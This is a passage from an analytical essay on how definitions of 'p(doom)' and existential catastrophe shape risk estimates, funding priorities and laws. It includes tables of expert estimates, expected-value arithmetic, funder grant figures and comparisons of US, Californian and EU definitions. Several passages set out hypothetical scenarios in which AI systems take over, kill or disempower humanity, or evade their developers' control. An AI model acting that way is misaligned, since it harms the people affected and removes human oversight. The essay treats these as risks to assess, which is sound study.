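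Reports on AI Impacts' survey contain a smaller error. Gizmodo wrote of "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the question about uncontrollable AI had a median of 10%, and Gizmodo's wording again omits disempowerment.

Time frames can also change when an estimate is repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The mistake may come from the post Hubinger was replying to, in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years means a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks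 containment* (2026) correctly reported the event, the period and that the estimate was over 10%, not exactly 10%.

Shendruk mainly argues that p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage, since nobody has data on how often AI causes extinction. That is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, and the wording effects support it. But her table lists estimates from five well-known people under the single heading "P(doom)", which she defines as extinction, with no dates or conditions. Readers can't judge even a hunch without knowing what it is about.

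*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) narrows p(doom) in the same way. It presents the term as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence and lists Hinton at 50%, but its footnote defines the term as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Hinton's remark may not have been about extinction. By contrast, If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Christiano's 20% and 46% from 2023 and states the event each figure refers to.

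Leaving out part of a definition can also make an estimate that includes financial losses sound like an estimate of deaths alone. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks for the years 2025 to 2030. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if current trends continued. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) said the harm "could kill millions", but a cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion and hurt nobody would also meet the study's definition. The researchers warn against combining the percentages into one total because the risks overlap.

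### Which figures can be compared?

The table lists the event, deadline and condition separately for each of the main figures and for two more from October and November. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports an estimate by Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports one by Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind.

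| Who | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | None | Median 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years | None | Median 5% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | None | Median 10% |
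| Harvard audience, 2026, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | Development largely unimpeded | Median 40–60% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI reduces population below 5,000 | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
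| Turner, 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None | One in three |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction from AI | None stated | None | At least 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | About 10% |
| MIT study's experts | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | 2030 | Current trends | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |

The language models can be compared with the researchers in the first row because both groups answered the same question, although three years apart. The three researcher rows can be compared with one another to measure the effect of wording. Hubinger's and Turner's figures can also be compared, since they are for the same event over nearly the same ten years. The two figures may be consistent, because one in three is above 10%.

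Nanda's figure looks similar to Hubinger's but has no deadline, so Nanda's ten-year figure could be much lower. The summit attendees and the tournament experts both estimated risk by 2100, but the eightfold gap between their estimates combines the effects of four years of AI progress, a different group of people, a wider range of causes and the addition of disempowerment.

It would be convenient to have an exchange rate, such as halving every estimate that includes disempowerment to get one for extinction. For a single person the conversion is

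P(extinction) = P(extinction or disempowerment) × share of those cases that are extinction

People disagree about how much of the existential risk from AI is risk of extinction. Two respondents could both put existential risk at 10%. If one thinks nine in ten of those cases would be extinction and the other thinks one in ten would, their probabilities of extinction are 9% and 1%.

Knowing the typical share would not be enough to convert a survey's median either. Take three respondents:

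| | Extinction or disempowerment | Share that is extinction | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| C | 50% | 2% | 1% |

The median for the broad event is 10% and the median share is 50%. Multiplying them gives 5%, but the real median for extinction is 2%. The organisers could have found this only by asking each respondent a second question.

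## How should the definition change what gets priority?

Even a perfectly specified probability of doom would not tell a foundation what to fund. The foundation would also need to know how far each project lowers the probability of a bad outcome, how bad that outcome is, and what the project costs:

priority = (reduction in probability × badness of the outcome) ÷ cost

If a project affects several outcomes, its total benefit is the sum of its effects across all of them. Someone who defines doom as an event and counts only its probability ignores how bad each outcome is. This gives the same weight to every outcome that meets the definition and no weight to the rest.

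### Three projects at the same price

Suppose the forecaster with eight scenarios can pay for one of three equally expensive projects:

- A *refuge* turns half of scenario 1, in which AI kills everyone and only unfeeling machines remain, into a world where 10,000 people survive under permanent AI rule.
- *Takeover prevention* halves scenarios 1 to 4, the ones in which AI takes control.
- *Work on lock-in and values* halves scenario 6, in which human values drift beyond what we would endorse, and scenario 7, the permanent dictatorship.

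The table shows how many percentage points each project takes off the forecaster's probability of disaster, assuming for now that a good outcome replaces whatever the last two projects prevent.

| Definition | Refuge | Takeover prevention | Lock-in and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal extinction | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| End of intelligent, sentient life | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 0 | 8 | 0 |
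| Most value lost, impartial welfare view | 0 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Most value lost, human-values view | 0 | 8 | 7.5 |

Takeover prevention comes first or joint first in every row, so this forecaster could fund it without deciding what doom means. The definition matters more for the other two projects, and it also matters when prices differ. At half the price, the refuge would beat takeover prevention on literal extinction, removing 4 points for the same money, compared with 3 for takeover prevention. In the last three rows, the refuge would achieve nothing at any price. Work on lock-in and values would overtake takeover prevention on the human-values view if it were 7% cheaper, but on the impartial welfare view it would have to cost about a third as much.

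The case for the refuge also depends on where the threshold is set. Its 10,000 survivors are enough to avoid threshold extinction at 5,000 people, but far fewer than the million needed to avoid unrecoverable collapse.

All these scores still treat the outcomes they count as equally bad. Suppose that on the human-values view scenario 6 is worth 45 units out of 100, just low enough to count as a disaster, and the other disasters are worth nothing. Takeover prevention then gains 8% × 100 = 8 units. Work on lock-in and values gains

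(5% × 55) + (2.5% × 100) = 5.25 units

The two projects looked almost equal when the forecaster counted disasters, but one is now worth half as much again as the other.

### A safer world that is worse

Losses too small to count as disasters can matter as well. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that terrorists could soon build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The paper splits the effect of such a choice into two parts:

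change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K is the value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript 0 means without the world government and 1 means with it. If the future is worth 100 units without the government, the change is

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4

The government prevents an expected loss of 1 unit and causes a loss of 5. An altruist following Bostrom's *maxipok* rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still favour the government.

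One commenter under *Against Maxipok* (2026), a summary of the paper, replied that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample can't refute it. It should be judged by whether people who follow it choose better than people who follow some other rule. The commenter also suspected that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, and so already count as existential catastrophes. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a good practical argument for maxipok, because a project is easier to carry out when rival powers support it.

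### Survival times flourishing

William MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (Forethought, August 2025) argues more generally for looking beyond catastrophe. It uses his formula of survival times flourishing, where flourishing is the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing. Removing every threat to survival would then gain

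0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every future in which we survive as good as it could be would gain

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

which is 36 times as much. Even raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every threat to survival.

For other values of survival (S) and flourishing (F), the ratio is

S × (1 − F) ÷ ((1 − S) × F)

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the series gives ratios from 1.9, for 65% survival and 50% flourishing, to 9,801, for 99% survival and 1% flourishing. The ratio is above 1 whenever the survival figure is larger than the flourishing figure. MacAskill says his argument fails for people with a very high p(doom). If flourishing is 10%, that means a p(doom) above 90%.

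MacAskill cites estimates in Forethought's announcement of the series to show that survival is likely. Two of them, about 4% from Metaculus and 1% from superforecasters, are estimates of extinction risk, so they leave out a takeover that spares people, which he counts as failing to survive. He has complained elsewhere that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk. Correcting the mistake would not overturn his conclusion, because even at 50% survival the ratio would be 9.

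The *Supplement* adds that the worlds that need saving may be the ones least worth saving. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average flourishing is 10%. But if somebody has just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that the world is badly run is 38 in 40, or 95%. Expected flourishing is then

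(0.05 × 19%) + (0.95 × 1%) = 1.9%

so preventing the catastrophe did only about a fifth as much good as it seemed.

Larks, a commenter, doubted that danger and bad government are so closely linked. Competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI, but it has also produced much of human progress, so a world that narrowly survived might turn out very well. MacAskill replied that competition may not bring the same benefits in a world with advanced AI, though he felt torn. The fivefold discount therefore seems too uncertain to apply to real projects.

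### Can anyone improve the far future?

MacAskill thinks that if his case fails, it is probably because of tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would produce. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that we know the most likely sources of existential risk and some ways to reduce them. But nobody has much evidence about how to steer a civilisation over centuries, and most attempts would probably help in some futures and do harm in others.

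One reply listed deliberate improvements that lasted, including the abolition of slavery and votes for women. But those campaigners wanted to change the laws they lived under, and could see whether they were succeeding. Derek Shiller gave a more relevant reply, arguing that attempts to shape the distant future have faded because people's goals vary and unexpected events intervene, and that AI may help people build institutions that keep promoting the same goals. Such institutions would make lasting influence more likely, though that influence could be bad as well as good.

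The same question arose over Christiano's 2023 estimates, which included a 15% chance that humanity ruins its future in some way other than a takeover or mass death. A reader suggested that working to prevent this might be a great opportunity, since so few people were doing so. The reply was that such an outcome is probably much harder to influence than takeover, because it would happen later, after AI had already done a huge amount of superhuman work.

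The *Supplement* estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel. It also estimates that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale. Taken literally, these numbers make an extra dollar for flourishing worth about 100 times as much as one for survival. Yet the *Supplement* concludes only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". That caution is sensible because tractability is the least certain of its estimates, but it suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on multiplying them.

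It is also unclear whether AI safety counts as preventing extinction or as improving the future. In March 2025 the EA Forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week*, about whether extra effort should go to preventing "our extinction" or to improving futures in which we survive. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth. On that definition, most work to prevent an AI takeover counts as improving the future, since the AI systems would still exist after killing us. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that someone who cared only about the survival of human-originating civilisation would have no reason to work on AI alignment. But Davidmanheim counted AI safety among the tractable ways of preventing extinction. Maxime Riché objected that people contradicted each other, some calling work on survival and work on flourishing the same thing and others saying that one is far more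 tractable.

jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, saw little point in the debate because few projects predictably serve one aim and not the other. This seems right about takeover prevention, which scored well under every definition in the example. It is less true of refuges, which do nothing for how well people live afterwards, or of work on values, which does little to keep anyone alive.

### How small is the target?

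MacAskill's 10% figure for flourishing depends on near-best futures being rare and people being unlikely to reach one. *No easy eutopia* acknowledges that if most surviving civilisations would end up close to the best, there is more to gain from ensuring survival. If survival were at 80% and flourishing at 90%, raising survival to 100% would add 0.18 to expected value, while raising flourishing to 100% would add only 0.08.

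The essay compares a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a reader who accepted that the island is tiny asked why we should steer for it, since we will probably miss and it might be better to improve the ship and look for calmer water nearby. Moorhouse, who wrote the essay with MacAskill, replied that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding the action with the highest expected value. He found it plausible that the strategy most likely to produce a great future could have a lower expected value than others, for instance if it meant concentrating power and hoping that whoever held it chose well. He also allowed that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one. In practice, he hoped, people aiming for the island and people improving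 the ship would do similar things, since concentrated power looks bad for both goals. If he is right, the case for preventing a dictatorship doesn't depend on the figure of 36.

That figure is fragile for another reason. MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of what we expect. Suppose someone decides that such a future would be ten times better than they had thought, and changes no other belief. Flourishing falls from 10% to 1%, and the ratio rises from 36 to

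(0.8 × 0.99) ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) = 396

But no project that anyone could fund today has become more useful. The ratio measures the room for improvement, and most of that improvement may be unachievable.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* takes this further. If the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the value possible. Work on flourishing would then be astronomically more important than work on survival, however intractable it was. The essay criticises MacAskill for understating this implication, but the implication is also a reason to distrust the method. The essay's doubts about prediction are more persuasive. For example, a space treaty signed now could do harm if superintelligent advisers would have helped us write a better one later.

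### Total welfare

People who want the most total well-being would fund takeover prevention mainly because of scenario 3, in which billions live comfortably on Earth and unfeeling machines take the rest of space. Nobody dies in that scenario, but it accounts for 4 of the project's 7 points in the impartial welfare row. Scenario 4, in which conscious successors kill us and flourish, accounts for none. A commenter under Forethought's announcement quoted an exchange in which the economist Tyler Cowen put Bernard Williams's question about superior aliens to the philosopher Peter Singer. Cowen said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied that Cowen had just met one.

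Even for people who aim at total well-being, it can be hard to find projects that are clearly good. Another commenter, Ben West, gave the example of legal rights for digital minds. Such rights might protect enormous numbers of beings from harm, but those beings would so outnumber humans that we would effectively lose power at once. Granting these rights could therefore be a high priority on the impartial welfare view but a catastrophe to someone who defines doom as disempowerment.

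### People alive now

Someone who cares only about people alive today can estimate deaths and ignore the future of the galaxy. Suppose each disaster would strike while today's eight billion people are alive. The refuge has a 2% chance of saving 10,000 people, or 200 lives in expectation. Takeover prevention lowers the chance that AI kills everyone or nearly everyone by 4 percentage points, which saves about 320 million lives in expectation. In the literal extinction row, these two projects scored 2 points and 3 points.

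Work on lock-in and values saves no lives in this example, though it gives people a 2.5% chance of escaping a dictatorship. If the war in scenario 8 would kill five billion people, a project that halves its 3% probability saves 75 million lives in expectation, but the project scores zero on every definition based on extinction.

The *Supplement* shows how much spending this narrow concern could justify. The US government values reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. MacAskill expects some of this willingness to pay to lead to action as the danger becomes clearer, whereas hardly anyone now alive would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. Rohin Shah, commenting on the announcement, was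 less confident, because people often fail to protect themselves when doing so takes foresight. David Mathers added that a company might see little benefit in holding back if its rivals would carry on.

### Suffering

For people who give priority to preventing suffering, the worst of the eight scenarios may be the dictatorship, in which everyone survives. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, allowing for uncertainty about ethics. Suppose the dictatorship contains suffering that would make it worth −20 units if suffering and happiness counted equally. It is then worth −80 at a weight of 4 and −200 at a weight of 10. Compared with a good outcome worth 100, the losses are 180 and 300, so halving the chance of dictatorship gains

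2.5% × 180 = 4.5 units, or 2.5% × 300 = 7.5 units

On the impartial welfare view, takeover prevention gains 7 units, so which of the two projects ranks higher depends on which value in MacAskill's range is used. He suspects, though he says he is far from certain, that creating good things is generally a higher priority than preventing vast suffering, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something terrible.

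Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that measures against one risk can increase another. The three-project example has so far hidden this by assuming that a world saved from AI takeover turns out well. It might end up under a human dictator instead. If the 8 points that takeover prevention saves are spread over the remaining outcomes in proportion to their current probabilities, the chance of dictatorship rises by

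8 × 5/84 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

Someone who cared only about suffering could see this as a serious drawback of preventing a takeover, because the machines in scenarios 1 and 3 feel nothing. They would judge it differently if AI systems in power were likely to create minds that suffer.

On some views, survival has negative expected value. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the idea that there is a limit to how good the future can be, which a pleasant civilisation around one star would nearly reach, but no limit to how bad it can be. If someone filled all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with misery, the loss could be more than 10²² times the most that survival could gain. Even a minuscule chance of that would outweigh the benefits of surviving. A commenter under *Against Maxipok* doubted that so many miserable lives could exist, since people could choose to die, but a digital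 mind might not be able to switch itself off.

### Does it matter whether everyone dies?

In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that it matters whether the probability that "we all literally die" is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that the answer makes little difference to his own priorities. He reasoned that a world run by AI systems that don't care much about humans already seems pretty bad for humans.

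For someone who works on preventing takeovers and cares about the long-term future, he is probably right. Suppose losing control of the future would destroy 100 units of value, and the deaths of everyone alive would destroy 1 more. Preventing a takeover is worth 100.1 units if the takeover has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 100.9 if the chance is 90%. Even someone who cares only about people alive now can ignore the chance of death when choosing between two ways of preventing the same takeover, because it changes the value of both by the same factor.

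The definition does matter when preventing a takeover competes with a different goal. Suppose that slowing AI development would reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point but delay medical advances that would have saved 20 million people, and that a takeover either kills everyone or leaves everyone living comfortably. For someone who counts only the lives of the 8 billion people alive today, slowing down saves 8 million lives if a takeover has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which is fewer than the delay loses. If the chance is 90%, it saves 72 million, which is more. If some takeovers would kill only part of the population, this person should use the expected share of people killed, which Greenblatt puts at about 50%, rather than his 25% chance of extinction.

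The chance of death also matters for projects that would help only after a takeover. Besides refuges, these include a proposal in the *Supplement* to choose AI systems' goals so that even a superintelligence that disempowered us would produce a good future. Goals that made AI systems slightly kinder to humans could save billions of lives if systems that took over would otherwise probably kill everyone, but would save few if they would almost certainly spare people anyway.

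## Have definitions changed what funders and governments do?

Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, its staff often ask how much a grant against global catastrophes reduces the chance of an event "that endangers billions of people". Existential risks are meant to be a subset of global catastrophic risks. The glossary defines them much as Ord does, as risks that humanity will lose its long-term potential, and includes permanent totalitarian rule.

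The question and the definition can favour different grants, because a disaster can destroy humanity's potential without endangering billions of people. In the scenario where AI rules and unfeeling machines take the rest of space, billions live comfortably on Earth. A grant to prevent that scenario would score badly on the question and very well on the definition. A grant to prevent the war that civilisation recovers from would do the opposite.

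Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator*, a programme for future leaders in the field, describes the current aim as preventing worldwide harm to people that is severe and perhaps permanent. That aim excludes harm to conscious machines but includes pandemics that most people would survive, which someone worried only about extinction could ignore. Coefficient Giving also pays for AI work that has little to do with existential catastrophe on any definition. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises $10–30 million from the funder for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

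The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has the wider mission of supporting the long-term survival and flourishing of "sentient life". For 2026 it planned to give away $20–40 million, including $2–4 million for animal welfare, which a definition confined to humans would not support. Another $2–4 million was for human self-enhancement. In explaining that category, the organisers warn that AI could replace the human species entirely, "and we don't want that". But conscious machines would also be sentient life, so the fund seems to combine the impartial welfare view with an attachment to humanity itself.

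Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, ran a public fund called the Longtermism Fund, which later became the Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund's stated target is extreme risks from emerging technologies, and since 2022 it has granted more than $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Its nuclear grants fit that target even if most people would survive a nuclear war, but they would not fit a fund for preventing AI takeover.

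The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million after 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its remit of improving the long-term future could include almost anything with lasting effects, but in recent years the fund mostly paid for work on AI risk, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, aims to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Much of its research is about conflict between AI systems, which might threaten one another by creating minds in torment. Preventing such threats would not make anyone's extinction less likely, so a funder who counted only extinction would not fund this work.

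### Machine welfare, dictators and the far future

Definitions seem most likely to matter for research on AI welfare. This research does nothing to keep *Homo sapiens* alive, but on the impartial welfare view it could help show whether a future full of machines would be worth having.

In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding some areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and by default not to enter new ones. *An update from Good Ventures* gives the moral status of digital minds as an example of what it would not fund. Moskovitz explained in the comments that every cause takes some of his energy, and that he found it harder to spend that energy where he lacked conviction. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, the research group Rethink Priorities speculatively estimated that the change had cost it significant funding for work on digital sentience. Good Ventures became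 open to the subject again in October 2025. The stated reasons concerned energy, conviction and the availability of other donors, not who counts as humanity.

Other funders had begun supporting work on digital sentience by then. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview Philanthropy set up in 2025 with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Longview's *Request for Proposals* followed in 2026, with typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million. Longview justifies this spending on the grounds that AI systems might be sentient, or that people might wrongly believe they are and, out of misplaced sympathy, block measures that reduce risk.

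A reliable test for machine sentience would be worth funding even for someone who cared only about humans. The definition of humanity would matter much more once a machine passed it. Far more money for sentience research may come from neuroscience. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour.

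The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a dedicated budget, the Freedom Track, for finding ways to keep AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. It planned $2–4 million for the track in both 2025 and 2026. This fits the dictatorship scenario, which a funder concerned only with extinction or AI takeover would ignore. Coefficient Giving counts permanent totalitarian rule as existential in its glossary, but its AI programme has no separate heading for it. Grants to prevent an AI-assisted coup would presumably come under governance and policy.

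Improving the long-run future gets much less. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants:

- $103,000, or 0.3%, for Forethought, which published MacAskill's case for flourishing;
- $200,000, or 0.6%, for the Center on Long-Term Risk;
- $706,000, or 2%, for ACS Research, the group led by Jan Kulveit, who works on gradual disempowerment;
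- $1.5 million, or 4%, for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.

These figures cover one funder's grants, not organisations' whole budgets, so they don't measure how much anyone values each aim. But they are far from MacAskill's illustrative ratio of 36 to 1 in favour of flourishing. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified 86% of the money for the 89 recommended organisations as AI and 7% as biosecurity. Although the fund is meant to serve all sentient life, it spent its money much as it would have if its aim were to prevent an AI catastrophe.

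### What the laws count

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess both kinds of risk and to plan for the basic needs of survivors, which would make no sense if the Act covered only extinction.

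The narrow definition of existential risk evidently did not limit the scope of RAND's assessment, published in 2024. The assessment covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND's later study of whether AI could cause extinction found that nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to do so, so a list based on extinction alone might have left them out. For AI, the assessment considered human disempowerment as well as damage to economies and infrastructure.

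California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

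In the European Union, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act treats loss of control as a risk in its own right. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone dies or anything is damaged.

| Scenario | US Act: existential risk | US Act: global catastrophic risk | California | EU code: loss of control |
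|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI kills everyone, unfeeling machines remain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. AI keeps 3,000 people | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Comfortable life under AI rule | No | Arguable | Only if an incident does enough harm | Yes |
| 4. AI kills everyone, conscious successors flourish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Everyone voluntarily becomes a new kind of being | Literally, yes | Arguable | No | No |
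| 6. Human values drift | No | Arguable | No | No |
| 7. Permanent human dictatorship | No | Yes | Only if AI helps with weapons | No |
| 8. A war that civilisation recovers from | No | Yes | Only if AI helps with weapons | No |

Some of the entries depend on how the scenario unfolds. If AI systems' industrial growth killed everyone over decades, as Greenblatt thinks possible, a court might struggle to treat that as a single incident under California's law. The European entry for scenario 3 assumes that AI systems escape control. In gradual disempowerment, people might be able to switch off each model and still have lost their influence, because no company or country could do without them.

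The dictatorship is the most awkward gap in these rules. The AI systems do what the dictator wants, so there is no loss of control as the European code defines it. California's law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and that exclusion might apply to a ruler who had changed the law first. The AI Act's underlying concept of systemic risk is broader than the code's category. It includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so it could cover some routes to dictatorship or to manipulated values.

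A law can make a scenario less likely even if the law's definition of risk doesn't cover it. California's threshold for the risks that large developers must assess in advance is 50 casualties, or about one person in 160 million, far below anything philosophers would call existential. But a company that keeps its models under control to avoid a $1 billion accident also makes an AI takeover in which no one dies less likely. A definition based on lost potential would describe the stakes more accurately, but a regulator could hardly enforce it without first establishing what the future was worth.

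### "Extinction" in public statements

When the Center for AI Safety introduced its May 2023 statement, it said that people found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. It hoped a single sentence would make this easier. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said a short text could unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies.

Neither explanation accounts for the choice of "extinction" over "existential catastrophe". The statement probably used "extinction" because everyone understands the word and hardly anyone publicly defends the outcome, whereas "existential" would have needed a definition that the signatories might have disputed. Torres complains that the word hides disagreement about successors, but that may be why it was useful. The statement also compared extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which most people would probably survive, so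 even this statement did not treat extinction as the only thing worth a global effort.

Public warnings about AI narrowed in 2023 and had broadened again by 2025. Two months before the 2023 statement, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The 2023 statement used a narrower term, "extinction". In October 2025 the same institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry were among those who signed. The concerns it listed ranged from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so they would include a comfortable life under AI rule.

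The wording may be wider partly because the request is bigger. The 2023 statement didn't commit its signatories to any particular policy, while a prohibition needs support from people who don't expect AI to kill them but do fear losing their jobs or their liberty.

In 2026 both kinds of language were in use. In September, Hubinger wrote about AI killing all humans and Christiano wrote about irreversibly losing control. The Survival and Flourishing Fund quoted the 2023 sentence to help justify funding human enhancement. Taken far enough, enhancement could itself cause literal extinction, as in the scenario where everyone voluntarily becomes something other than human.

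### Does the wording move the money?

Coefficient Giving changed its wording without changing its priorities. In October 2025 it renamed its programme on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says it did so because some people had taken the old name to mean opposition to AI or to technology in general. It did not plan to leave any grant areas or change how it assessed grants. The update also says that work towards the best possible futures could count as reducing "the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes". Under that definition of risk, a funder can describe nearly any worthwhile AI project as risk reduction.

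Its spending has also changed while its definitions stayed the same. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, attributes the increase to better AI models, which made safety experiments more tractable, so progress came to depend more on money and talent than on finding useful lines of research. The team acted on this early in 2025, months before the programme was renamed. Berger's own change of mind was about facts. He had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but says the pace of AI progress persuaded him.

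Funders made other choices for practical reasons. The Transformative AI Fund, which is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, will support work on pathogens and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. This restriction can't follow from a definition of catastrophe, because a plague that killed everyone would be equally final whether or not AI had helped to design it. The fund set this limit because it sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing because its managers want to do other work, and because many of the grants they found most exciting created legal or reputational risks for the charity that housed it. Longview is closing its public fund to concentrate on advising major donors.

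These closures also affect small donors. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the donation platform approached eight possible evaluators of projects to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. Only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for assessment in 2026. If it does well, donors may for a time have a recommended fund for nuclear war and none for AI because of which evaluators were available.

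The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides some evidence on the other side. It justifies its animal welfare round by arguing that its mission covers sentient life and animals are sentient, so it should help them. The funding fits the mission's wording, but that doesn't show that the wording led to the funding. The organisers may have wanted to help animals anyway and found that the mission allowed it.

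*Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* raises a concern about an effect in the other direction. It argues that when organisations switched from talking about longtermism to talking about global catastrophic risks, they may have attracted more money but neglected long-term projects that don't prevent catastrophes. It suggests, as a guess, that public relations drove almost all of the change. The glossary's explanation is that these risks could also kill many people soon, and both explanations could be true.

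The essay's argument would explain the small sums for flourishing, but so would doubt among funders that anybody can steer the far future. A definition could also discourage people from applying, an effect that would not appear in grant figures. If that were happening, Cremer and Kemp's objection to a field built on one minority's values would be stronger.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is the closest thing to a test. Three groups of evaluators with different briefs could all consider the same eligible applications. The last column shows the results from a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's judgements.

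| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
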